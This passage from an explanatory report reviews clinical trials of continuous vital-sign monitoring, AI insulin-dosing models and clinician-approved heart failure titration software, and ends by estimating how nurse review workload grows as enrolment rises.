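At Wake Forest's hospital in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, where Khanna and colleagues ran their trial, patients wore a wrist monitor called ViSi Mobile. It measures oxygen saturation, heart rate, breathing rate and the heart's electrical activity, and estimates blood pressure from the time each pulse takes to travel along the arteries. The readings go over the hospital's wireless network to a screen at the nursing station. When a reading crosses a limit, an alert appears at a central station and on the phone of the patient's nurse. If the nurse does not deal with it, the alert goes to other nurses on the ward and then to the unit manager.

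Two European trials used different sensors and limits. *Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications* (Posthuma, Breteler and colleagues, 2024) describes SHEPHERD, which tested an adhesive chest patch at two Dutch university hospitals. WARD-AMS, by Syan and colleagues, tested a chest sensor and a wrist-mounted oxygen probe at West Middlesex University Hospital in London.

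| | Wake Forest | SHEPHERD | WARD-AMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats a minute) | Above 110 | Below 40 or above 120 | Below 45 or above 130 |
| Breaths a minute | No alert | Below 8 or above 24 | Below 4 or above 30, or a 30-second pause |
| Oxygen saturation | Below 90% | Not measured | Below 85%, or below 80% |
| Blood pressure | Mean below 65 mm Hg | Not measured | Not measured |
| Temperature | No alert | Above 39.0 °C | Not measured |
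| First to receive the alert | Patient's nurse, by phone | Ward nurses, by handheld device | Nurse in charge, at a screen |

If Martin, the invented bowel surgery patient, had a heart rate of 115 on the ward, he would set off an alert at Wake Forest but not in Amsterdam or London.

How long a reading must stay abnormal before it triggers an alert matters as much as the limit it must cross. The London system waits between 30 seconds and two minutes for most readings, compared with SHEPHERD's 14 minutes, and alerts at once if saturation falls below 80%. In Aagaard and colleagues' data from 716 patients, limits taken from NEWS, the early warning score, would have produced a median of 137 alerts per patient per day. Removing faulty readings cut this to 101, and also requiring the abnormality to last a set time cut it to 19. On a 25-bed ward, that would still be roughly one alert every three minutes.

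In SHEPHERD, nurses who received an alert first looked for a harmless cause, such as physiotherapy. If they found none, they measured the patient's vital signs themselves, calculated an early warning score and followed the hospital's usual rules for calling a doctor. They could also change a patient's alert limits if the readings stayed abnormal and they found no complication. In London, the nurse in charge logs the alert and tells the bedside nurse, who can call the ward doctor by day, the on-call doctor at night, or the hospital's rapid response team.

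### The Wake Forest trial

Khanna and colleagues tested whether this kind of monitoring helps, using two wards of about 25 beds each. One ward, chosen at random, began with visible readings and alerts, while the other began with hidden readings. The wards swapped about every four weeks for a year, from October 2020. This is a cluster crossover design, in which whole wards rather than individual patients switch between the two kinds of care.

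Every patient wore the device and had manual checks every four hours. In the comparison group, staff covered the wrist monitors and turned off the nursing station screens, leaving only emergency alerts for extreme readings, such as an oxygen saturation below 80%. The trial therefore measured the effect of letting staff see and respond to the readings, and it recorded low-oxygen episodes equally well in both groups.

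The analysis covered 798 patients at higher risk of heart complications. They were either at least 65 years old, or at least 45 with a risk factor such as diabetes or high blood pressure. The time measurements below cover the first 48 hours of monitoring.

| Outcome | Readings and alerts visible (404 patients) | Readings hidden (394 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time with saturation below 90% | 70.8 minutes | 103.5 minutes |
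| Median time with heart rate above 110 | 66.0 minutes | 72.6 minutes |
| Median time with mean pressure below 65 mm Hg | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| New oxygen therapy | 224 patients | 214 patients |
| Naloxone, which reverses opioid painkillers | 37 patients | 55 patients |
| Rapid response call | 33 patients | 44 patients |
| Transfer to intensive care | 21 patients | 31 patients |
| Heart muscle injury | 60 patients | 65 patients |
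| Death in hospital | 4 patients | 7 patients |

Only the difference in oxygen saturation was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, those with visible monitoring spent 14% less time with saturation below 90% (95% confidence interval 5% to 22%). The adjustment included death and transfer to intensive care, which is questionable because both happen after monitoring starts and monitoring might affect them. But the unadjusted median time below 90% was also shorter with visible monitoring.

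Most of the other differences also favour visible monitoring, but the trial was far too small to show whether they are real. Khanna and colleagues estimate that it needed at least ten times as many patients to test outcomes such as transfers and rapid response calls. They also say it is unclear whether 30 fewer minutes of low oxygen over two days matters to a patient. The lack of an effect on blood pressure is less surprising, because few patients had low pressure for long, so nurses had little to correct.

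Fixed limits triggered the alerts, although Aagaard and colleagues note that ViSi Mobile's maker promotes it as using machine learning to identify patients who are getting worse. The trial is therefore evidence about continuous measurement with simple alerts, and does not show whether a machine-learning model would do better.

The study also does not explain how nurses contributed to the improvement. Khanna and colleagues had planned to grade each response on a four-point scale, from no action to a rapid response call, but nurses' bedside actions were too poorly documented to analyse. About the same share of patients in each group started oxygen therapy, so extra oxygen prescriptions do not explain the improvement. The researchers think nurses probably took small steps that are rarely recorded, such as waking patients, repositioning them or telling them to breathe deeply.

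That explanation is plausible, but nobody knows how many alerts the nurses answered or how quickly. If they answered most alerts promptly, the 14% reduction may be close to what this system can achieve. If they ignored many, which Khanna and colleagues consider possible because of alarm fatigue, the same sensors might achieve a larger reduction on a better-staffed ward or with fewer alerts.

### Other trials on surgical wards

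The SHEPHERD study examined whether patients were more disabled three months after surgery than before it, an outcome closer to what patients care about. Posthuma and colleagues counted a patient as newly disabled if their score on a World Health Organization questionnaire had worsened by at least five percentage points, or if they had died. They planned to include 1,320 patients and introduce the patch on four wards, one after another.

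Two of the wards switched to other patients because of the COVID-19 pandemic, a hospital merger then moved the remaining Amsterdam wards, and the researchers stopped at 747 patients. Only one ward had started using the patch. New disability occurred in 39.1% of patients with the patch and 43.7% of those without it. Posthuma and colleagues did not test the difference statistically because the sample was too small to support a conclusion. Missing answers could also have skewed the result, since about 27% of the patch group had no result for this outcome, compared with 16% of the others.

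Staff recorded leaks at the surgical join, the complication Martin's team fears most, in 17.0% of patients with the patch and 12.2% of those without it. Closer monitoring could have led staff to diagnose more leaks, or the groups may have had different operations and risks. The hospital records did not reliably show when staff first noticed each complication, so the trial cannot show whether the patch led to earlier treatment.

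The Danish WARD (Wireless Assessment of Respiratory and Circulatory Distress) programme has produced a more encouraging result in a randomised trial of 400 surgical patients, published in 2025. Khanna and colleagues report that continuous monitoring reduced the time with saturation below 88% by an average of 47 minutes a day. This appears much larger than the Wake Forest effect of about 33 minutes over two days, but the Danish figure is a difference in means, which a few patients with very long episodes can raise, while the Wake Forest figure is a difference in medians.

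Khanna and colleagues suggest that the Danish system's AI and phone display may explain the larger effect, but the AI's role is uncertain. According to Syfrah, a trial directory, the version used in a later WARD trial alerts nurses' smartphones when a reading crosses a predefined threshold. Better filtering of brief abnormalities or a clearer display could have helped even if the system learned nothing from past data.

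That later trial is designed to measure the outcome missing from the earlier ones. According to DecenTrialz's *Effect of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring With Alerts on Postoperative Complications*, it aims to enrol 504 patients at three sites after major abdominal surgery for cancer and compare the severity of their complications over 30 days. It was still recruiting in January 2025. The WARD researchers have also completed a study of a possible harm. MedPath's *Does Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Increase Investigations and Interventions in Complication-free Patients?* describes their hypothesis that alerts lead staff to order more tests and treatments for patients without complications.

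Despite its name, WARD-AMS is a separate British trial, and it comes closest to measuring the staff response. All 200 patients wore sensors, and half were randomly assigned to have their alerts switched on. The main outcome is the time from a patient's first serious abnormality to the first recorded response. This time averaged 154 minutes in an earlier pilot, and the trial is large enough to detect a fall to about 60 minutes. Syan and colleagues had finished recruiting by December 2025 and planned to submit the results by mid-2026.

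The trial's definition of a response may favour the alerts. It includes a rapid response call, a transfer or an important new treatment, but also a nurse's note acknowledging an alert. Staff in the comparison group receive no alerts to acknowledge, so the alerting group could appear to respond faster even if its patients got treatment no sooner. The separate analysis of time to treatment will be more informative, although Syan and colleagues expect only about 30 patients to have an abnormality that the trial can analyse.

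Syan and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of earlier randomised trials on general wards. With continuous monitoring, the odds of death were 5% lower and the odds of major complications were 29% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trials used different sensors and limits, and the analysis did not account for who received the alerts or what the recipients were supposed to do.

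### Abnormal readings in patients who recover well

Continuous monitoring has not clearly reduced complications, perhaps partly because abnormal readings are so common after surgery. In *Time to detection of serious adverse events* (2025), Jensen, Eriksen and colleagues followed 505 patients after major abdominal surgery as part of the WARD programme. The first severe abnormality on the monitor came a median of 42.8 hours before a serious complication, while clinicians first suspected a problem a median of 13 minutes before it. This suggests that monitoring could give staff almost two days' notice.

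But an early abnormality is a useful warning only if patients who stay well do not have it too. In another WARD analysis, *Continuous monitoring of vital sign abnormalities*, patients who had a serious complication during monitoring had a median of 272 minutes of abnormal readings, only slightly more than the 259 minutes for the others.

Guldager, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Vital signs during complication-free recovery after major surgery*, looked at the longest low-oxygen episode in each of 600 patients whose readings were hidden from staff. The median episode lasted nine minutes below 88% oxygen saturation, both in the 277 patients who had no complications within 30 days and in the 323 who had at least one. About a quarter of each group had an episode longer than half an hour, so an alert set to go off after 30 minutes below 88% would have flagged about the same share of both groups.

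These studies group many kinds of complication together, and there is no obvious reason why low oxygen should predict a wound infection two weeks later. An abnormality could still be a useful warning of a specific problem. Aagaard and colleagues describe a WARD study that linked longer periods of low oxygen to later heart muscle injury. Low oxygen may also be worth correcting whether or not it predicts anything else. The Danish results are evidence against using one set of vital-sign limits as a general warning that a surgical patient is about to get worse.

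### Insulin doses after heart surgery

Some monitoring after surgery requires a more exact decision than whether to visit the patient, such as how much insulin to give. Blood glucose often rises after heart surgery, even in people without diabetes, and high levels are associated with infection, kidney injury and death. Intensive care staff lower it with insulin, but too much can push glucose dangerously low. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, cite a study in which only 15% of patients had appropriate glucose control on the first day.

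Their model, GLUCOSE, recommends an insulin dose every hour during that day. It uses more than 70 pieces of information, including recent glucose readings, other drugs and whether the patient is on a ventilator. A clinician would decide whether to give the dose, so GLUCOSE would be an advisory tool (A1) on the five-level scale.

GLUCOSE uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the highest total reward over time. Each training example has four parts: the patient's condition in a given hour, the insulin dose, a reward based on the result, and the patient's condition an hour later. The aim was to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The model learned entirely from old records, without testing doses on patients.

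A model that learns from records may favour a dose that clinicians almost never gave, because the records contain no bad results from it. Desman and colleagues used a method that lowers the estimated value of such doses. Their model also estimates the whole range of likely results for each dose, not just the average. This helps it distinguish a safe dose from one that usually works but occasionally causes a severe drop in glucose.

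The training data came from 5,228 patients at a Boston hospital. Desman and colleagues tested the model on another 920 patients from that hospital and 649 from a database covering many US hospitals. They then chose ten patients from each test group and asked two senior endocrinologists (specialists in hormones and diabetes) what dose they would have given each hour. The endocrinologists saw each patient's whole record, including the doses given and the glucose levels that followed, while GLUCOSE used only the information available at that hour. The table shows how far, on average, each set of doses was from the endocrinologists'.

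| Source of the doses | Boston patients (units of insulin) | Patients from other hospitals (units of insulin) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who treated the patients | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| GLUCOSE | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Senior intensive care doctors, with the whole record | 0.82 | 1.58 |
| Junior intensive care doctors, with the whole record | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| Nurse practitioners, with the whole record | 1.23 | 2.28 |

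GLUCOSE's doses were significantly closer to the endocrinologists' doses than the treating clinicians' were. Its differences from the other three groups were not statistically significant. Two more senior doctors, who did not know where each set of doses came from, rated the model's doses as at least comparable to the clinicians' for safety and effectiveness.

This is a good result for a model without hindsight, but agreement with experts does not mean better glucose control. The largest disagreements in the Boston test group occurred when glucose was around 142, near the lower end of the range that guidelines recommend for critically ill patients. Clinicians gave an average of 5.9 units in these cases, while GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. The records contain outcomes only for the doses clinicians gave, so nobody can observe how the same patients would have done on the lower dose.

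Desman and colleagues tried to fill this gap by estimating statistically how well the model's doses would have worked, and the estimates favoured GLUCOSE in both test groups. The estimate for the Boston patients is probably too favourable, because the researchers trained 200 versions of the model and picked the version that scored best on those patients. The estimate for the other hospitals avoids that problem, but it still relies on the records containing everything that influenced the clinicians' doses.

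Patients also spent the most time in the target range when their clinicians happened to give the dose GLUCOSE would have recommended. This could mean the recommendations were good, or that both the clinicians and the model chose small doses for stable patients, whose glucose would have stayed in range anyway. Desman and colleagues call for a silent deployment followed by a clinical trial. Only a trial would show how often nurses and doctors accept the doses and whether patients do better as a result.

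### After the patient goes home

Hospitals cannot rely on a patient's last vital signs in hospital to decide who needs monitoring at home. In a WARD study that Aagaard and colleagues describe, 90% of patients who later returned to hospital had at least one sustained abnormality before discharge, but so did 85% of those who did not return. Home monitoring can add other information, such as photographs of redness around a wound, questionnaire reports of pain or vomiting, and a rising heart rate from a wearable sensor.

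Each of these is useful only if someone can interpret it and reach the patient. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Breakdowns Between Provider Teams and Patients in Post-Surgery Care*, interviewed 13 surgeons and nurses and four patients about recovery from stomach and bowel surgery in the United States. All the staff worked for one large academic health system. The study is too small to show how often problems occur, but it describes in detail how they arise.

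Some problems begin before the patient leaves the hospital. Outpatient nurses rely on a summary from the hospital team, and they described summaries that listed the wrong drug dose or said a surgical drain had been removed when it was still in place. A nurse who spots the contradiction may be unable to resolve it because the surgeon is operating or the junior doctor who knew the patient is off duty. Software that used the same summary to interpret Martin's symptoms would start with the same wrong information.

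Patients can send wound photographs through an online portal, but nurses said that many were grainy or too close, and that they could not judge how red the skin was. The nurse then forwards the picture to a doctor, who may also find it inconclusive and ask the patient to come in. Even a sharp photograph cannot show how deep a wound is or how it feels to the touch. A tool that immediately prompted patients to retake poor photographs might save a day, but some patients would still need an examination.

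Questionnaires and home measurements depend on the patient's effort at a time when moving hurts. Hospitals may ask patients to record their food, bowel movements, weight and blood pressure. One patient told Yao and colleagues that she had to do this in the morning, at noon and at night, and that getting up was very painful at first. A missing entry is hard to interpret. Martin might skip his morning questions because he feels well, or because he feels too ill to reach his phone. A wearable patch takes less effort, but a nurse cannot tell from it whether he has eaten.

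Several staff members said that many general hospitals cannot afford to ring patients routinely after discharge, although some cancer centres do. At other hospitals, patients have to notice a problem themselves and report it. Their call or message usually reaches a triage nurse, who may not have the training to tell normal inflammation from a deep infection. The triage nurse may pass it to a specialist's nurse, who passes it on when the specialist is free. One staff member could not recall any note telling patients when to expect a reply. One patient left hospital with an appointment a month away and felt that someone should have checked on him sooner.

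These gaps are more serious at night and on weekends. On the ward, an unanswered alert can pass to another nurse in the building. At home, a patch can detect a fast heart rate at two in the morning, but a team that works office hours, like the Rotterdam nurses, would not see the alert until morning at the earliest.

Yao and colleagues showed patients storyboards of a voice assistant, wearable sensors and an app for wound pictures, but did not test any of them in use. In *Distinguishing artificial intelligence from robotic execution in total knee arthroplasty*, Malik, Wu and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence on wearables and patient questionnaires during recovery from knee replacement as early, and call for studies that connect monitoring to treatment and outcomes. The WARD researchers are extending their work in this direction. DecenTrialz's *Continuous Wireless Monitoring of Vital Signs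 and Automated Alerts* lists a study of real-time alerts for patients in hospital and at home, which is still recruiting.

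## Monitoring chronic conditions when a clinician approves each change

Chronic illness usually changes more slowly than a patient's condition after surgery. Ruth, the invented patient with heart failure, tends to get worse over days or weeks, so a nurse can often respond to a reading the next morning without harm. But the readings come from Ruth's own scale and blood pressure cuff, and she may forget to take them or weigh herself in her shoes. A nurse can't walk over to check, and one nurse may follow hundreds of patients like her.

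Delay can harm these patients as much as error can. In heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. Guidelines recommend four classes of drug, which doctors start at low doses and raise in steps while checking blood pressure, kidney function and potassium. Few patients complete this process, called titration. In an American registry, 1% of eligible patients were taking target doses of all three drug classes examined (cited in Gautam, GC and colleagues, 2026, *Digital and algorithmic strategies for guideline-directed medical therapy initiation and up-titration*). A British audit found that 46% of patients admitted with heart failure in 2024 promptly received all four recommended drugs (cited in Navarese, Leader and colleagues, 2026, *Design and Architecture of a Generative-AI-Supported, Nonphysician-Delivered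 Model for GDMT Optimization*).

Infrequent appointments explain part of the gap. If Ruth needs eight dose increases and her doctor makes one at each three-monthly visit, she will reach full treatment after two years. With an increase every two weeks, she would get there in about four months. Software can shorten the interval by collecting readings at home and proposing the next dose. Requiring a clinician to approve each proposal gives Ruth some protection against a harmful dose, but may delay a useful increase.

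### Insulin doses confirmed on the morning round

Insulin for type 2 diabetes needs similar repeated adjustment. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* that fewer than a third of patients who take it reach their treatment goals. They attribute this partly to complicated prescribing, fear of low glucose, and clinical inertia (leaving a treatment unchanged when it needs to change).

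Researchers tested a machine-learning model called iNCDSS at three hospitals in Shanghai. The 149 patients had poorly controlled diabetes, and doctors had admitted them to specialist wards to lower their glucose.

On the first day, every patient received insulin on a schedule that an endocrinologist had chosen. Some took a long-acting insulin alone, some a premixed insulin, and some a long-acting insulin with extra doses at meals. Staff measured glucose by finger-prick before each meal and at bedtime, and the meter sent the results to the hospital's records. The model used these results, the patient's other information and the current insulin schedule to propose doses for the next 24 hours. On the morning round, a doctor reviewed the proposal and confirmed it or set a different dose. This cycle continued for five days. The model adjusted only the number of units, not the type of insulin,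 and the patient's other diabetes drugs stayed the same.

Ying and colleagues randomly assigned 75 patients to this arrangement and 74 to doses set by three senior endocrinologists, each with more than ten years' experience. All the patients wore a continuous glucose sensor to measure the results. They could not see its readings, and the doctors did not use them in treatment decisions, so the sensor did not influence the doses in either group.

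Patients in the iNCDSS group spent 76.4% of the time with glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, compared with 73.6% in the other group. The trial used a noninferiority design, which tests whether a new method is worse than the standard one by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case six percentage points, or about 86 minutes a day. The estimated difference was 2.7 points in favour of iNCDSS, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better. The worst result in that interval, about 39 fewer minutes a day in the target range, is within the margin, so iNCDSS met the criterion for noninferiority. The interval includes zero, so the trial does not show that iNCDSS did better than the specialists.

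Safety results were also similar. No patient in either group had a glucose level below 40, and similar numbers in each group had a reading below 54. Patients in the iNCDSS group received less insulin, a median of 27.2 units a day against 30.2, but this difference disappeared once Ying and colleagues adjusted for patients' starting doses.

### What 752 accepted doses can show

Doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations, or 98.9%. Each patient received about ten recommendations, or two a day, so each injection probably counts as a separate recommendation.

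Because doctors changed so few doses, the good glucose control must have come mostly from the model's proposals. But the trial tested the model and the doctor together, since a doctor reviewed each dose for every patient and could reject it.

Doctors departed from the model's proposed dose eight times, which is too few to show whether their review made patients safer. The main article does not explain these departures. A doctor might have prevented an episode of low glucose, acted on a preference or made a good dose worse, and nobody can observe what would have happened on the proposed dose.

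The trial could also have missed a rare but serious fault. If the model proposed a dangerous dose once in every 500 recommendations, a set of 760 would contain one or two on average, with a 22% chance of containing none. A hospital that used the tool for 100 patients, with two recommendations each a day, would get a dangerous proposal about every two and a half days and would rely on its doctors to catch it. The trial included no deliberately wrong doses, so it cannot show how many the doctors would have noticed.

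The trial's five days on a specialist ward also left out much of what makes diabetes hard to manage. The hospitals served standard meals, although patients could eat other food too, and the trial excluded people with severe infections or severe heart, liver or kidney disease. At home, patients skip injections and change their diets, and no doctor visits each morning. Ying and colleagues think an updated version could help patients after discharge, but testing this would require a new trial.

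Kavak, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *AIDCare*, describe a platform for diabetes care at home that estimates the carbohydrate in a photographed meal, tracks exercise and calculates insulin doses. Clinicians can inspect the AI's recommendations and adjust its settings through a portal. In tests with invented patient profiles, the software moved data reliably and its language model correctly identified the type of request 81% of the time. It is still unknown whether a busy clinician would open the portal often enough to catch a bad recommendation.

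### Heart failure treatment from home

Three recent randomised trials tested clinician approval with heart failure patients living at home. *Digital Platform to Optimize Guideline-Directed Heart Failure Therapy* (DeVore, Majmudar and colleagues, 2026) reports one of them, AIM-POWER, in which patients weighed themselves daily and took their blood pressure and heart rate twice a day. Every two weeks, a platform called BiovitalsHF sent their clinicians suggestions for starting drugs or raising doses. The suggestions followed published guidelines, and clinicians made the final decisions, according to the trial's design paper, *A Digital Platform to Optimize Guideline-Directed Heart Failure Therapy* (Devore, Xie and colleagues, 2025).

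In VITAL-HF, a clinician wrote each patient's treatment plan, and a digital platform and health coaches helped carry it out (DeVore, Green and colleagues, 2026, *Remote digital intervention targeting heart failure medical therapy*). In an earlier pilot of the same approach, the software sent the study team an alert proposing the next step after a week of acceptable readings. If a clinician approved it, a prescription went to the patient's local pharmacy, and blood tests were ordered if necessary. This is A2, human-confirmed execution, on the five-level scale. Staff reviewed the pilot's alerts three or four times a week, according to *Patient Perspectives on Digital Interventions to Manage Heart Failure Medications*, so a proposal might wait a day or two. That delay matters little for a planned dose increase but could matter a great deal for a patient who suddenly becomes breathless.

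The ASSIST-HF SIRIO trial enrolled 60 patients recently treated for newly diagnosed heart failure at a hospital in Stevenage, England. Every two weeks, a research administrator with no medical training met or telephoned each patient in the AI group, asked scripted questions about symptoms, and entered the answers into the software with the patient's weight, blood pressure and latest blood results. The software retrieved relevant passages from heart failure guidelines and gave them to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, which proposed a change or no change for each class of drug.

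The designers limited what the model could propose. For example, it could not propose a higher dose of certain drugs if the patient's potassium was too high, and after a warning sign such as chest pain or fainting it had to recommend escalating to a clinician instead of raising the dose. A remote cardiologist reviewed every proposal during the visit, made any changes and issued the prescriptions. Because the cardiologist had no contact with the patient, they could catch a poor inference from the recorded facts but could easily miss a symptom that the administrator had failed to record.

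| Trial | Patients and length | What clinicians approved | Result with the tool | Result with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM-POWER (DeVore and colleagues) | 122 patients, 90 days | Drug suggestions every two weeks | Treatment score rose by 1.72 on a scale from 0 to 8 | Rose by 0.44 |
| VITAL-HF (DeVore and colleagues) | 178 patients, six months | An individual plan and its dose changes | Treatment score rose by 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 12 | Rose by 1.4 |
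| ASSIST-HF SIRIO (Navarese and colleagues) | 60 patients, 12 weeks | Every proposal, during the visit | Fuller drug treatment and fewer hospital admissions | Less complete treatment and more admissions |

AIM-POWER and VITAL-HF both used prescribing as their main measure. Higher scores should help patients, because earlier trials showed that these drugs reduce deaths and hospital admissions, but neither AIM-POWER nor VITAL-HF was designed to confirm that benefit. The smaller difference in VITAL-HF may partly reflect its comparison group, which also received connected blood pressure cuffs and scales. VITAL-HF recorded four possible safety events in the digital group and seven under usual care, too few to compare reliably. Companies also had a stake in both results. Story Health funded VITAL-HF, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health Trial Of A Digital Platform To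 Optimize GDMT* lists Biofourmis, the company behind BiovitalsHF, as the sponsor of AIM-POWER.

In ASSIST-HF SIRIO, patients in the AI group had a visit every two weeks, while the timing of usual-care visits depended on need and available appointments. Critics objected that the extra visits could explain the benefit. Navarese, Leader and colleagues (2026, *Reply*) replied that frequent contact was an intended part of the service and that they had not tried to isolate the AI's effect. That is a fair answer for a hospital deciding whether to adopt the whole service, but it leaves open whether the same administrators and cardiologist would have done as well with a printed flowchart instead of the AI.

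Simpler software has produced large improvements in dosing. Gautam and colleagues describe Medly Titrate, a randomised trial of 108 patients in which nurses used a platform with fixed rules to support dose changes every two weeks. After six months, 82% of patients in the programme had reached their target or highest tolerable doses, compared with 54% under usual care.

Giving doctors advice without changing the schedule of care has worked less consistently. In one of the six trials that Gautam and colleagues reviewed, doctors saw an alert listing missing heart failure drugs while they entered orders in hospital. By discharge, doctors had added a recommended class of drug for 34% of patients, both with and without the alerts. In another trial, doctors newly prescribed one recommended drug to 30% of patients when an alert appeared during the appointment, 16% when they received a separate message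 listing eligible patients, and 12% under usual care. The reviewers conclude that digital tools work better within a pathway that schedules repeated reassessment. As with deterioration alerts on the ward, much of the benefit seems to depend on giving someone an opportunity to act.

The Stevenage trial also provides some evidence about what approval added. The cardiologist agreed with all the proposals early in the trial and 93.4% at the end. Most disagreements occurred because the model was too cautious, for example when a patient's potassium was near the limit, and the cardiologist's review then protected patients from undertreatment. Strict safety limits are a plausible cause of this excess caution. Counting only the proposals that a clinician makes more cautious would therefore underestimate the value of review in chronic care. But only 30 patients used the tool, and every comparison group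 in these trials received usual care, so none of the trials compared the same proposals with and without a clinician's approval.

Home monitoring has not always improved how patients feel. In *Effect of a digital health intervention on outpatients with heart failure*, a randomised trial of 175 outpatients, the digital group kept up their measurements well and their self-care improved more than the other group's, but their quality of life did not. That programme emphasised education and healthy habits, whereas the trials in which drug treatment improved gave clinicians a specific change to approve. This comparison is only suggestive, because the trials also measured different outcomes. *Wearable devices and cardiovascular health*, a 2026 review, reports mixed results for hospital readmissions and deaths. It notes that most programmes combine devices with extra contact from staff, and that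 this contact may be one of the ways they help.

### Nurse time per patient

*Conversational AI for remote monitoring in heart failure* (2026) describes an automated system that telephoned 86 outpatients every week for a year to ask about their symptoms and vital signs. Patients completed 3,919 of the 4,272 scheduled calls. The system generated 1,962 alerts, which heart failure nurses reviewed before deciding what to do. The nurses took 648 actions, about one for every three alerts. Most were calls to the patient, and about 8% were medication changes.

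Nurses spent 2.4 minutes per patient per week on this, or about ten minutes a month, compared with 6.2 minutes a month in the Rotterdam blood pressure programme. The difference is unsurprising, since heart failure can worsen faster and causes a wider range of symptoms than high blood pressure. The heart failure figure covers only nurses' time, so a clinic would also need to allow for doctors' time and technical support.

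Patients in the telephone programme had a 61% lower risk of death or a heart failure admission than 40 patients who received usual care (confidence interval 4% to 84%). One patient in the programme died of heart disease (1.2%), compared with four in the usual care group (10.0%). Such small numbers make the estimate uncertain, and the study did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

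### Device use as a sign of chronic pain

A rise in Ruth's weight is fairly easy to interpret, but a patient's use of a spinal cord stimulator is harder. This implant sends electrical pulses to the spinal cord to reduce chronic pain, and patients can change its strength, switch programs or turn it off. Someone who turns it off may have given up on it or may be feeling better.

Dickerson, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From behavioral signals to therapy management*, tested software that looks for changes in this behaviour. The model uses 64 days of device-use data, along with details such as age, region and previous contact with staff. The researchers trained it on data from 747 patients to recognise patterns that tended to come before a patient asked for help and had the device reprogrammed. Some of the researchers belong to BIOTRONIK NRO, part of the company whose monitoring system supplied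 the data, so the company has an interest in a favourable result.

The researchers set a very strict threshold for flagging a patient-day. On data held back from training, 28.8% of flagged patient-days matched a reprogramming, compared with 0.77% of all patient-days. The flags caught only 8.6% of the reprogrammings, so the software could supplement ordinary follow-up but not replace it.

From August 2025 to March 2026, a patient-support team received a ranked list of patients each day and aimed to review two of them. Staff read each patient's history, decided whether to make contact, and if so tried up to three times by text message or voicemail. They reviewed 188 cases and reached the patient in 152. In 124, the patient described a problem related to the treatment, most often a wish for more relief or pain in a new place. In another 21, the patient was stable or had changed their routine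 on purpose, and in seven there was an outside cause, such as another illness or a mistake in using the device.

The contacts led to reprogramming in 40 cases, advice to change the strength or program in 32, and a discussion of treatment in 31. Staff referred 19 cases to a clinician and kept watching in 35. Some cases had more than one result. Dickerson and colleagues describe the system as having a human in the loop, but that human was usually a member of the support team. The software suggested which patients to contact but not how to treat them, and the patient's doctor still made the clinical decisions that were outside the team's remit.

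Two of their cases show why a conversation helped. The patients had similar usage records. Both had switched programs often, turned the device off for days and had it reprogrammed repeatedly. But one rated the pain at 7 out of 10 and needed further reprogramming, while the other rated it at 2 and was very satisfied with the latest setting.

Staff found a treatment problem in 82% of contacts, but that figure is less impressive than it looks because their form had no category for false alarms and nobody called a comparison group of unflagged patients. Many people with chronic pain would probably say they wanted more relief if someone asked. Pain scores fell by an average of 20% in the 53 treatment-related cases with a later score, but pain often eases after a bad spell whatever staff do.

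The software also needed fairly complete data. It made no prediction for a patient who was missing 26 or more days of data in the previous 64, or three or more in the last week. A patient who stopped sending data altogether would therefore stop getting predictions, though they might particularly need a call.

### How review load grows with enrolment

The software can process another thousand patients at little extra cost, but the nurses' work grows roughly in proportion to enrolment. The telephone programme's figures give a simple estimate:

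nurse hours per week = patients × 2.4 minutes ÷ 60

The programme also produced 0.46 alerts for each scheduled weekly call (1,962 ÷ 4,272), so nurses spent about 5.2 minutes on each alert. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical clinic that has 20 nurse hours a week for reviewing alerts.

| Patients enrolled | Alerts per week | Nurse hours needed | Time per alert with 20 nurse hours |
|---|---|---|---|
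| 250 | 115 | 10 | 10.4 minutes |
| 500 | 230 | 20 | 5.2 minutes |
| 1,000 | 459 | 40 | 2.6 minutes |
| 2,000 | 919 | 80 | 1.3 minutes |
| 5,000 | 2,296 | 200 | 31 seconds |

The clinic can follow 500 patients at the pace of the original programme. With 5,000 patients, a nurse who reviewed every alert would have half a minute for each. The clinic could still report that a nurse had reviewed every alert, but the nurse would not have time to phone patients, which is how Ruth's nurse found out that Ruth had run out of tablets.

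These are averages, and alerts do not arrive evenly. For example, flare-ups of chronic lung disease are more common in winter, so a clinic staffed for its yearly average would fall behind when its patients were sickest.

Because titration ends, the approval workload levels off unless the clinic starts more patients each week. In a programme like Ruth's, it keeps rising until as many patients leave as join. Suppose a clinic starts 20 patients a week on a 12-week titration programme, with a proposal for each patient every two weeks. After the first 12 weeks, it will have 240 patients in the programme and 120 proposals a week to approve. At five minutes each, these will take ten hours of a clinician's time a week.

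A clinic can limit the work by capping the number of reviews, as the stimulator pilot did. On a typical day, about 29 (1.89%) of the pilot's 1,541 eligible patients were waiting for possible review, and staff aimed to review two. Over the whole pilot, the model flagged 833 patients and staff reviewed 175, so about four in five never had a review. If enrolment doubled and the team stayed the same size, about 58 patients would be waiting each day for the same two places. Patients waiting for review could still contact their clinic as usual, but a cap would be dangerous in a programme where patients relied on staff to notice that they were getting worse.

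Grouping alerts reduces the work with less risk. The Rotterdam nurses had 42% fewer items to handle after combining each patient's alerts from the same day. A clinic can also raise its thresholds, though it will then miss more patients who need help. Its other options are to hire more nurses or to let the software handle routine cases without individual approval, as already happens with AI prescription refills in Utah.

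## What clinicians' overrides show

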